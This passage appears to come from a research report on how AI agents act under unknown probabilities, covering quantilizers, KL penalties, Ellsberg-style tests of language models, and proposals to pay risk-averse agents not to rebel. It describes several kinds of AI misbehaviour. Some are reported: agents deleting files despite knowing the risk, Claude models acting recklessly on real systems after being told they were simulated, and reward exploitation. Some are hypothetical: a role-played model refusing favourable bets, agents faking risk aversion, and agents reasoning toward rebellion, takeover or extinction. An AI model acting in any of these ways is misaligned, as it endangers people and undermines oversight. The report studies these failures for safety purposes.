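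These scores are also subject to the winner's curse. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment and reported the best result. This is common in the field, but a real offline agent couldn't test this way. The rival shown in each row is also the best scorer among many. The penalty test reused settings chosen for the version without a penalty, which favours that version.

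Ni and colleagues also prove that the Bayesian policy can beat the worst-case policy by a definite margin on a dataset they construct. A model that fits all the data but is badly wrong elsewhere can determine the worst case even if it is very improbable, whereas its effect on an average shrinks with its probability. The proof doesn't show how common such datasets are.

The main limitation for safety is that the scores are average returns, which favour averaging methods, as they did in the test of 20 algorithms. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

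### Better-shaped hypothesis sets

Some of the performance lost to pessimism comes from a badly shaped hypothesis set. SAC-N, a popular method, trains several estimates of every action's value and uses the lowest for each action. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) shows that this amounts to using a box-shaped set, in which every action can have its worst value at once. The planner who treated both bridges as weak made a similar mistake.

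With a box, a coin flip between two actions can't help, just as it couldn't when an adversary could make both server patches fail. Chenreddy and Delage's first alternative, the convex hull, contains only the estimates and their weighted averages. If one estimate gives two actions values of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10, the two values add up to 10 everywhere in the hull, so the coin flip is always worth 5. Their second alternative is an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the estimates and accounts for how the actions' values vary together.

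They compared the sets on small control tasks, with 100 as the score of a good reference policy. These are the results for the smallest datasets:

| Task | Box | Convex hull | Ellipsoid | Policies that produced the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an ageing machine | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| Swimming up a river | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
| Balancing a pole | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |

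With 100 times as much data, the box-shaped set came within 6 points of the best alternative on every task. So the set's shape matters most when data are scarce, which is also when a designer has the least evidence for choosing a shape.

Part of the ellipsoid's advantage came from being less pessimistic. An ellipsoid that covered all the estimates scored 55 on the river task, while one that left out the most extreme tenth scored 60. On two of the four tasks, every version did worse than the policies that had produced the data. Chenreddy and Delage used different tasks from Ni and colleagues, so their results don't show whether a better-shaped set would beat averaging where the data are poor.

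### When the reward itself is wrong

An agent can have excellent data about the world and still pursue the wrong reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on grass and dirt. But she never thought of lava, so the function doesn't penalise it, and when the robot encounters lava it drives straight in.

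Their solution is to treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · G)

Here G is the average true reward a robot would earn in the training environment by following the written function, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training environment has no lava, reward functions that differ only in the reward they give for lava fit the evidence equally well.

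Suppose a robot can save six steps by crossing two squares of lava, and each step has a reward of −1. The robot doesn't know the reward for a square of lava, which could be −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst reward goes around the lava, because crossing could lose 20 to save 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend planning for the worst reward, while *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the average.

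The averaging robot would also go round if it thought unfamiliar ground was usually harmful, with an average value below −3 per square. The worst-case robot avoids the lava without that belief, but it would also avoid a harmless new kind of pavement. If every route crossed something new, it might have no acceptable way to reach the target.

In tests on a small grid, robots that combined this inference with cautious planning did substantially better than robots that took the written reward literally. They avoided lava even when the designer had given them no lava detector. When two sensors whose readings had always matched began to give different readings, the cautious robots went to a target that registered on both sensors, while the literal robots went to squares that registered as a target on only one.

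*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to define the worst case: separately for each state, once for a whole route, or by comparing each state with a baseline. Worst cases taken separately for each state can add up to a loss that could never happen, as they did with the two bridges.

Developers can apply the same idea to language models by training several reward models on people's judgements and scoring each answer by the lowest reward. Suppose three reward models score one answer 7, 7 and 6, and another 9, 9 and 3. The second answer has the higher average, but the first ranks higher under this rule because its lowest score is 6 rather than 3. The reward models here represent different guesses about the same preferences, whereas in maximin across groups of users they represent different people.

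Taking the lowest score protects against errors that the models don't share. If all three learned from the same judges, and those judges overrated confident answers, then a confident wrong answer could score 9 with every model, and the lowest score would still be 9. When the 3 is the mistake, the rule rejects an unusually good answer. The results with NEUBAY suggest that a designer should tune the strength of such a penalty for each task, but that requires a way to measure the true reward.

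### Staying close to a trusted policy

If designers don't know how a reward is wrong, they can limit how far the agent departs from behaviour they already trust. In 2016, AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer. It ranks a trusted policy's possible actions by estimated reward, keeps the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), and picks one at random, weighted by how often the trusted policy would take it.

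Write b(a) for the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and c(a) for a hidden cost that is never negative. The quantilizer takes an action with a probability of at most b(a)/q, so its expected cost is

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a) · c(a)

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the trusted policy, and this bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000.

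The quantilizer is also the best policy under a kind of worst-case constraint. Suppose an adversary can choose any hidden cost that averages at most 1 under the trusted policy. The adversary does the most harm by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. To keep the expected cost at or below 1/q, the agent must not raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The quantilizer gets the most estimated reward within that limit by raising the probabilities of the best actions as far as it can.

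The bound applies to each choice, so the risk accumulates over many choices. Over 10,000 independent actions, the trusted policy has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63%. The designers could avoid this by treating a whole day's work as one action, but then the agent would have to sample entire days from the trusted policy. The quantilizer will also almost never do anything brilliant if the trusted policy almost never does.

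Developers of language models use a softer limit. When they fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which has learned to predict text. The training maximises

E_π[r] − t · KL(π, b)

where r is the reward, b is now the base model, t sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the same divergence as in multiplier preferences. This too is a worst-case rule, because the expression equals

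min over c of { E_π[r − c] + t · log E_b[exp(c/t)] }

An adversary subtracts a hidden amount c from the reward for each answer and incurs a penalty that depends on how often the base model gives that answer. The penalty is smaller for rare answers, so the adversary subtracts the most from answers whose probability has risen by the largest factor relative to the base model.

An answer that the base model would never give stays impossible, because giving it would make the divergence infinite. How likely a rare answer can become depends heavily on how much divergence the training allows. If an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, a divergence limit of 0.01 keeps its chance below 0.2%, while a limit of 1 lets it rise to almost 10%. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a larger divergence, about 4.6, yet it keeps the chance to at most 0.01%, because it limits how much the probability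 of each action can increase, whereas a divergence limit only constrains an average across actions.

### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find a deeper problem with this penalty. The base model is a predictor of what people would do, not a trusted person, and a good predictor has to allow for behaviour it can't rule out.

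Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the base model assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. By the usual measure, the base model is still an excellent imitation of the person. But an agent that also takes the action one time in a thousand is at zero distance from the base model and infinite distance from the person.

An agent that seeks reward can exploit such gaps. When something simple happens for the first time, the base model has to consider the hypothesis that people behave as they always have until this event, and then do whatever earns the most reward. No past data can count against this hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relied on a similar construction, the disaster twin, to stay cautious. Here the construction reduces safety, because it makes extreme behaviour look like something a person might do.

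Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor that favours simple hypotheses, once an unprecedented event occurs the agent can earn nearly the maximum reward at a small total penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the program needed to specify the event and the goal. If 50 bits were enough to specify both, the total penalty would be about 50 bits, even if the agent went on acting for years. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events run out extremely slowly.

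The theorem is about an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so they also fine-tuned an agent against a real one, the language model Mixtral. Mixtral tended to give simple behaviour a non-negligible probability, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They suggest that their argument helps explain a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which too much optimisation of an imperfect reward lowered the true reward, even at a moderate distance from the base model.

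To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that is pessimistic about what the person would do. It considers several plausible models of the person, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If two models give an action a 30% chance and another gives it zero, the imitator never takes it, so an agent that has to stay close to the imitator can't exploit that action either. Nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to test the proposal. It also needs a person who can answer the imitator's questions, which will come mostly in situations that nobody has seen before.

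## How language models act when probabilities are unknown

A language model learns how to handle unknown odds from its initial training text and from later training. Nobody writes a hypothesis set or a decision rule into it, so researchers have to discover how it behaves by experiment. Several have started with the questions that Ellsberg asked people.

### Ellsberg's urns again

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered open models a choice between two urns of 50 balls each. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won a prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options, and counted how often each model chose the urn with the known ratio.

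Most of the models chose the known bag nearly every time. They came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The exceptions were the larger Qwen3 model, which behaved erratically, and one version of Olmo 3, which looked neutral only because it mostly followed the order of the options. When Kocher and colleagues offered people a similar bet, about 61% chose the known bag.

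Risk aversion doesn't explain the result. When the smaller Qwen3 model could reason before answering, it avoided the unknown urn even though it chose between sure amounts and gambles with stated odds almost exactly by expected value.

However, a rate near 100% shows that a model's choices are consistent, not that its preference is strong. Tak and colleagues had the models always produce their most likely next word, so even a slight lean towards the known urn would give the same answer every time. A better test would raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switched. If the known urn pays $30 and the model values money linearly, a model that prefers the known urn only to break ties would switch at $31. One that treats the unknown urn as a 48% chance, as Kocher and colleagues' median participant did, would switch just above $31.25. A maxmin agent that puts the chance of red between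 0.4 and 0.6 would switch just above $37.50.

The design also has a gap, because only red wins. An expected-utility maximiser that suspects the unknown urn holds 24 red balls would choose the known urn too.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mix, first with a $20 prize for drawing red and then with the same prize for drawing black. They also asked five other questions about preferences, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the most common human pattern.

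| Human pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the known urn for both colours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Play safe with a gain but gamble to avoid a loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Drive five minutes to save $5 on a cheap item but not on an expensive one | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
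| Take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but wait the extra day if both are a month away | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Gamble on a long-shot gain but pay to avoid a long-shot loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The urn question is the only one on which every model gave the human answer every time. If the models strictly preferred the known urn for both colours, no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn could explain their choices. But the question didn't let them answer that they were indifferent. A model that thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn loses nothing by choosing the known urn twice, so a small bonus for choosing the unknown urn would have made this test much more informative too. Also, a hundred answers from one model are more like a hundred answers from one person than one answer from each of a hundred people.

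A July 2026 study seems at first to point the other way. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measured how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility when choosing among 30 urn gambles, some of them ambiguous. The method assumes that

P(choose a) = exp(k · EU(a)) / Σ exp(k · EU(b))

where the sum runs over the available gambles. If k is 0, the model chooses at random, and as k grows it almost always picks the best gamble. For GPT-4o, the estimate of k was about 110 at the least random setting and 52 at the most random. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and two gambles that differ by 0.02, this means choosing the better one about 90% and 74% of the time. Claude showed no clear trend.

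A high k doesn't rule out ambiguity aversion, as Helzner points out. The method estimates the model's beliefs from its choices. If a model thinks a probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 and always plans for 0.4, the method can estimate its belief as 0.4 and rate it as maximising expected utility very well.

### A disposition, or a famous puzzle?

Many textbooks and papers describe Ellsberg's urns, usually noting that most people choose the urn whose mix of colors is known. A language model that makes the same choice may only have learned that answer from these texts. If it is averse to ambiguity in general, it should also tend to choose a familiar repair over an untested one when nobody mentions urns, whereas a model that only learned the urn answer might not.

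Models often answer a famous puzzle differently when it is disguised. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave models the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and an equivalent problem about a crashing aeroplane. Most models answered the two problems inconsistently. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B gave consistent answers across all the versions.

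In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) show that models readily copy human behaviour described to them. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about an invented experiment on coin-flip bets, then offered the models the same bets. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave a loss relative to an equal gain. The ratio was about 1.2 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for Qwen when the people in the report had been loss-averse, and about 1.1 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Qwen when they had sought gains. Whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

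In another test, the models read real scientific abstracts about loss aversion. GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.8 times as heavily as gains after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 times after one that reported almost none, and 1.09 times without an abstract. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on a bias can create the same bias in models, even when it describes the behaviour as a mistake. But they had instructed the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, so some of this effect may come from the models following that instruction.

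Bini and colleagues found something similar without that instruction. They first told the models to act as rational investors, which helped a little. When they added a summary of known human biases, the share of rational answers to three questions on gains and losses fell by about 29 percentage points.

Neither study tested whether copying explains the urn answers, so this evidence is indirect, but it makes recall a serious possibility. A more direct test is easy to design. People often prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely, so a model that copies people in detail should switch to the unknown urn when the known one offers a 10% chance of winning, whereas a maxmin agent with a wide hypothesis set should stay with the known urn. If the model follows a general rule, it should also give the same answers when the problem involves servers or suppliers instead of urns.

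Models seem to have some stable attitudes towards risk. In repeated games, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each model had its own style, from conservative to aggressive, which mostly persisted when its opponents changed. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models' risk attitudes cluster in a narrow part of the human range. These results make it more plausible that models also have a real disposition towards unknown odds, though neither paper measured one.

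*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closer to an agent's real situation. The models had to decide whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, without knowing their own chance of success. Their choices roughly maximised expected utility given the chances they reported, and all the models were risk-averse. They seem to have settled on a best estimate and acted on it. But the researchers inferred each model's utility function from its choices, so some of the measured risk aversion could be caution about an unreliable estimate, a problem that multiplier preferences also raised.

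### Recognising a danger and acting on it

An agent's answers to questions are poor evidence of what it will do. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared agents' answers with their actions, using 328 situations in which an agent could do harm with simulated software tools. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

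The model faced three tests for each situation. In the first, it read a short description and judged whether the action was risky. In the second, it judged a full record of the agent's steps. In the third, it took over just before the risky step and chose what to do next.

The models recognised the risk in over 98% of the short descriptions, but in 78% of the full records on average. When they had to act, they behaved safely 13% of the time, with a range from about 5% for the worst model to 26% for the best. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it wasn't clearly smaller for more capable models, or for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length.

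Tang and colleagues built the tests from cases where an agent had already done something risky, and counted an action as safe only if another model gave it the highest safety score, so the 13% doesn't describe ordinary use. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025. The gap is still hard to dismiss because the same models faced the same situations in all three tests.

The agents acted safely much more often when the researchers added a verifier, which is the same model in a separate role. The verifier reads a short description of each proposed action and objects if the action looks risky. The table shows how often some of the agents acted safely with the verifier.

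| Model | No safety instructions | With safety instructions | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

These agents had information about the danger but acted as if it weren't there. A more cautious rule, such as a worst-case rule, wouldn't have helped unless something prompted them to consider the danger when choosing. The verifier does this without changing the decision rule.

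### "This is only a simulation"

In 2026, Anthropic found cases of this problem with real consequences. During security tests, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they acted on real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported the first three cases in July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covered four in September.

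Suppose continuing is worth 10 if the system is simulated and −1,000 if it is real, while stopping to check is worth 8 either way. If q is the chance that the system is real, continuing has an expected utility of 10 − 1,010q, so an expected-utility maximiser should check if q is above about 0.2%.

Before it sees anything odd, the model might reasonably put q at one in a thousand, because testers usually know how they have set up their own tests. Continuing then scores about 9 and is the better choice. If the model then sees something 20 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation, q rises to about 2%, continuing scores about −10, and the model should stop. The model can make the right choice in both cases by updating q on the evidence, without a worst-case rule.

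Anthropic judged that the models went wrong by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

A maxmin agent would have stopped earlier if the highest q in its hypothesis set was above 0.2%. But the set might not have included "this is real". If the agent treats the testers' word as conclusive, q is zero under every distribution it considers, and no evidence can raise it. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers a set of hypotheses that covers a share β of the probability. With β = 0.99, it would leave out "this is real" at first, but include it once the evidence had raised q to 2%. With β = 0.95, it would still leave that hypothesis out at 2% and carry on.

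A designer could require the agent to keep treating "this is real" as a possibility, whatever anyone tells it. That would have prevented these incidents if the agent could stop and ask. But because a good simulation is supposed to look real, an agent that can't check would refuse every security test, including those that help people find and fix weaknesses. The rule works best when the agent has an easy and reliable way to check. A network block that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement would be safer still.

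We can't estimate from these incidents how often models make this mistake, because Anthropic looked for cases that had gone wrong. The models also ran without the security safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

### Written rules and needless refusals

Developers also give their models written guidance on caution. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take special care before destructive actions, because that is usually when waiting for a person to confirm is most worth the delay. Anthropic also asks Claude to be careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. This guidance keeps the possibility that the situation is real in the hypothesis set, even when the model assigns it a low probability.

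However, the constitution also treats excessive caution as having real downsides, so it is not a worst-case rule. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, likewise includes guidance to limit side effects and favour steps that people can reverse. Both documents leave the model to judge how much doubt is enough to stop.

That judgement can also err towards too much caution. Tak and colleagues offered the smaller Qwen3 model coin flips with possible wins and losses of $5 to $14. Normally it showed little sign of weighting losses more heavily than gains. When the prompt told it to act like a frightened person, it refused every bet, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. Across the 45 combinations where the win was larger than the loss, refusing gave up an average of $1.83 per bet. When the researchers induced fear by directly adjusting the model's internal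 activity, it also became more cautious but still responded to how good the bet was.

The frightened model was role-playing, so its refusals don't measure how often ordinary models refuse harmless requests. But they show that a prompt can make a model more cautious without making it better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. The tests by Tang and colleagues can't detect this failure, because all 328 of their situations were risky and a verifier that objected to everything would have scored perfectly.

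Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. In those tests, adding a verifier made the agent act safely in 55 percentage points more of the dangerous cases on average. The same gain here would prevent five or six dangerous actions. If the verifier also objected to 5% of the harmless actions, it would cause about 50 needless stops. Those stops are worthwhile if the danger is losing the only copy of a hospital's records and a person can clear each stop in a minute, but not if the danger is a misspelt heading or nobody is there to clear the stops.

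## Making AI agents risk-averse about resources

A verifier or a request for permission helps when an agent overlooks a danger. It does much less against an agent with the wrong goals, which might see the danger and go ahead because it wants the result. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest that caution could protect people even from an agent like this. They want AI companies to train agents to value each additional unit of money, computing power or other resources less than the one before. Such an agent would rather have a modest payment that it will probably get than a gamble on taking control, so people could pay it to cooperate.

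This is risk aversion, not ambiguity aversion, and the agent is still an expected-utility maximiser.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible. It thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it control of everything and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If its utility is proportional to its resources, people have to offer it more than half of everything to keep it from rebelling, even if it trusts them completely. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their promise, they have to offer more than 98%.

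Now give the agent constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so that wealth of w dollars has utility 1 − exp(−aw), with a = 0.01. This utility never reaches 1, however large w is, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars, with a 51% chance of receiving it, is worth

0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x))

which is above 0.5 once x exceeds 100 · ln 51, or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill give the figure as $394. The agent prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything.

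If p is the chance of being paid and s is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment has to exceed

(1/a) · ln(p / (p − s))

With s at 50%, the price depends heavily on trust:

| Chance of being paid | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | No payment is enough |

These sums are the present value of everything the agent expects to receive. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly because people could misjudge how risk-averse the agent is or how much it trusts them.

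The agent doesn't have to be this risk-averse. With a = 0.000001, it is almost risk-neutral for gambles of $1,000, but it would still prefer about $3.94 million to a 50% chance of getting everything. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a reasonable wage for an extremely capable agent.

The agent also doesn't have to be cautious with other people's money. A fund that wants it to maximise expected profit can pay it $67 for a profit of $490,000 and $391 for a profit of $980,000. These payments have utilities of 0.49 and 0.98, so the agent is indifferent between a certain $490,000 for the fund and a 50% chance of $980,000. Hedge funds already use bonuses to make cautious traders take more risk.

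### Why they chose CARA

The price stays low because utility has a ceiling. If utility had no ceiling, as with the logarithm of wealth, a large enough prize would always make rebellion attractive.

CARA agents also don't become bolder as they get richer. Because exp(−a(w + x)) equals exp(−aw) · exp(−ax), the agent's existing wealth w multiplies this term by the same factor for every option, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks them. This helps with training too, since developers can work out which gamble the agent should choose without knowing how rich it thinks it is.

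Finally, CARA satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so it avoids the usual money pumps, which an agent using maxmin expected utility can fall into. It also avoids a common objection to risk aversion. Someone who dislikes a single bet with equal chances of winning $110 and losing $100 might still accept 1,000 of them, which would earn $5,000 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 refuses the 1,000 bets too, because each independent bet multiplies the average of exp(−aw) by about 1.53, and a higher average is worse. A CARA agent with many copies therefore can't reason that they should all gamble because the results will average out.

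Thornley and MacAskill conclude that a CARA agent would have little reason to change its preferences, although they admit that preferring $394 to the universe at nearly the same odds seems unwise.

A deeper difficulty is that a rational agent can't be risk-averse about dollars if its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips and each dollar buys the same number of paperclips. To make it risk-averse, training has to change how it values paperclips or damage its beliefs or reasoning. Thornley and MacAskill expect training to change the agent's values, since an agent with bad beliefs or bad reasoning would do poorly in the rest of its training. This is plausible, but then the proposal depends on shaping the agent's real goals, which developers are assumed to have failed at. The defence is that a much wider range of goals would be acceptable, because an agent can value the wrong thing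 and still be safe to deal with, provided it values that thing in a risk-averse way.

### When payment fails

Too much risk aversion causes a different kind of bad behaviour. Suppose the agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. If its risk-aversion parameter a is 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09, so it cooperates. If a is 0.1, cooperating has 0.51 and stealing has 0.63, so it steals. The agent starts to prefer stealing at about a = 0.07.

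Payment also fails if the agent is nearly sure that a rebellion would succeed. An agent that thinks it has a 99.9% chance of taking control will cooperate only if it is even surer of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit, but reply that weaker agents will probably come first, and that these agents will have reason to doubt their chances, since any apparent opportunity could be a test. People could pay them to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe. But if that safety work doesn't succeed in time, the payments will only have delayed a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed.

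Outsiders could also make the agent offers. If the agent thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, the outsider can't win it over, however much they promise. Thornley and MacAskill think developers would usually be trusted more, because they can build a public record of paying. But the same arithmetic is alarming when the outsider is more credible, because an agent that is 90% sure the outsider will pay would change sides for $84, however much its developers offered.

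### Seizing control as a precaution

A risk-averse agent cares a great deal about avoiding terrible outcomes, so it might decide that taking control is the safest course. Thornley and MacAskill test this with an agent whose utility depends on the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Each dollar buys one blue paperclip. There is a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful rebellion would prevent it.

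If the agent cooperates, the chance of disaster stays at 20%. If it rebels, with a 50% chance of success, the chance of disaster falls to 10%. The agent cooperates, even though rebelling looks like the cautious choice.

The reason is that, under CARA with a = 0.01, a payment of 394 blue paperclips makes the loss from the disaster about 51 times smaller. A cooperating agent has a 9.8% chance of facing the disaster unpaid. It also has a 10.2% chance of facing it with the payment, which is as bad as a further 0.198% chance of facing it unpaid. Cooperating is therefore as bad as a 9.998% chance of facing the disaster unpaid, just below the 10% chance if the agent rebels.

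That margin is very thin, and it exists only if the payment arrives during the disaster and is still useful then. Suppose the disaster might also bankrupt the company that pays the agent, so the agent has only a 40% chance of being paid if the disaster happens. Cooperating then leaves a 12% chance of facing the disaster unpaid, and the agent rebels whatever the company offers. If the chance of being paid in a disaster is 90%, the chance of facing it unpaid falls to 2%, and cooperating is clearly the better choice for the agent. Developers would need to make the payments reliable in the worst circumstances, which is harder than making them reliable in general.

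The agent might also want control because the world is unpredictable. Any small action can change who meets whom and which people are born, and over centuries this could greatly change the number of paperclips. An agent that controlled everything wouldn't face this uncertainty. Thornley and MacAskill calculate how much more the agent would have to be paid to make up for it. They assume that a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips and add this kind of random variation to every other outcome, which raises the necessary payment from $392.95 to at most $393.18.

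It rises so little because the variation makes cooperation and a failed rebellion worse by the same factor. Only a successful rebellion is not made worse, and its utility was already close to the maximum. The result depends on the two factors being equal. At 51% trust, no payment would be enough if the factor for cooperation were 2.1% larger than the factor for a failed rebellion. At 90% trust, it would have to be more than five times as large before no payment would be enough. So the reply is much stronger for an agent that is confident of being paid.

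### Refusing risky instructions

An agent that never rebels could still be useless. With a = 0.01, the paperclip agent would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An agent this risk-averse about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill add that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates.

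Paying the agent to follow instructions helps here too, because it can use the money to soften a disaster. If q is the chance that the agent would receive the payment and be able to spend it during a disaster, it will accept an instruction that multiplies the risk of disaster by up to about 1/(1 − q). That is a factor of 2 when q is 50%, and 10 when q is 90%. If the risk was tiny to begin with, an ordinary instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the agent would then accept only if q were above 99.9%.

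Thornley and MacAskill don't consider this problem solved. They advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefer agents that follow instructions within fixed limits. For such an agent, the worst outcome is an extreme act of disobedience, so being cautious means doing as it is told. This seems right, but it makes the proposal a weaker safeguard, because if training fails and the agent ends up caring about welfare or something similar, its caution could be dangerous.

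### Would a worst-case rule do the same job?

Thornley and MacAskill don't claim that an agent that plans for the worst would be even easier to pay off, though it may seem so. The following is this report's inference from their example.

A maxmin agent scores cooperation by the lowest chance of being paid in its hypothesis set, and rebellion by the lowest chance of success. If the set includes "they will never pay", cooperating has a worst-case utility of 0. If it also includes "the rebellion will certainly fail", rebelling scores 0 too, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and raising the payment doesn't change that. If every hypothesis instead gives rebellion at least a 10% chance of success, the agent rebels, because cooperating still scores 0.

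This matters because developers control nearly everything an agent sees, so an agent that considers every hypothesis it can't rule out could easily include the one that every promise is false. It might then also seize control as a precaution. If it faces the disaster from the paperclip example and might never be paid, the worst case from cooperating is a 20% chance of the disaster with no payment to soften it. If rebelling has at least a 10% chance of success, it lowers that worst-case chance to 18%.

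A narrower set of probabilities can reverse the result. Suppose the agent has learned from long experience that the chance of payment is between 40% and 60%, but nobody has ever tried a takeover, and its chance of success could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. An expected-utility maximiser that uses the middle of each range puts both chances at 50%, so no payment will satisfy it. A maxmin agent uses the lowest chances, 40% for payment and 10% for takeover. If it also has CARA with a = 0.01, a payment of $29 is enough. If its utility is proportional to its resources, it requires a quarter of all resources, because planning for the worst probabilities doesn't make an agent risk-averse.

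Developers could therefore pay a maxmin agent less than an ordinary one to cooperate, but only if its set excludes broken promises and includes failed rebellions. Paying in advance could help. An agent that already holds $100, and would lose it in a failed rebellion, has a guaranteed utility of 0.63 if it cooperates, unless its set includes the possibility that the developers will take the money back.

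### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can't safely train an agent on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over to large ones. An agent that already has long-term goals might also fake risk aversion until its training ends. Thornley and MacAskill hope that training can make agents risk-averse before they develop such goals, because risk aversion seems simple and quick to learn.

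Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether the caution carries over to higher stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes gambles, then offered it hypothetical choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each choice, a CARA agent would pick a safe option, which represents cooperating with people.

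| Training method | Chose to cooperate at enormous stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | About 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, some with tied options | About 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity directly | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in four other models. They also trained a reward model that ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. So a model can identify this reasoning much more reliably than it can produce it.

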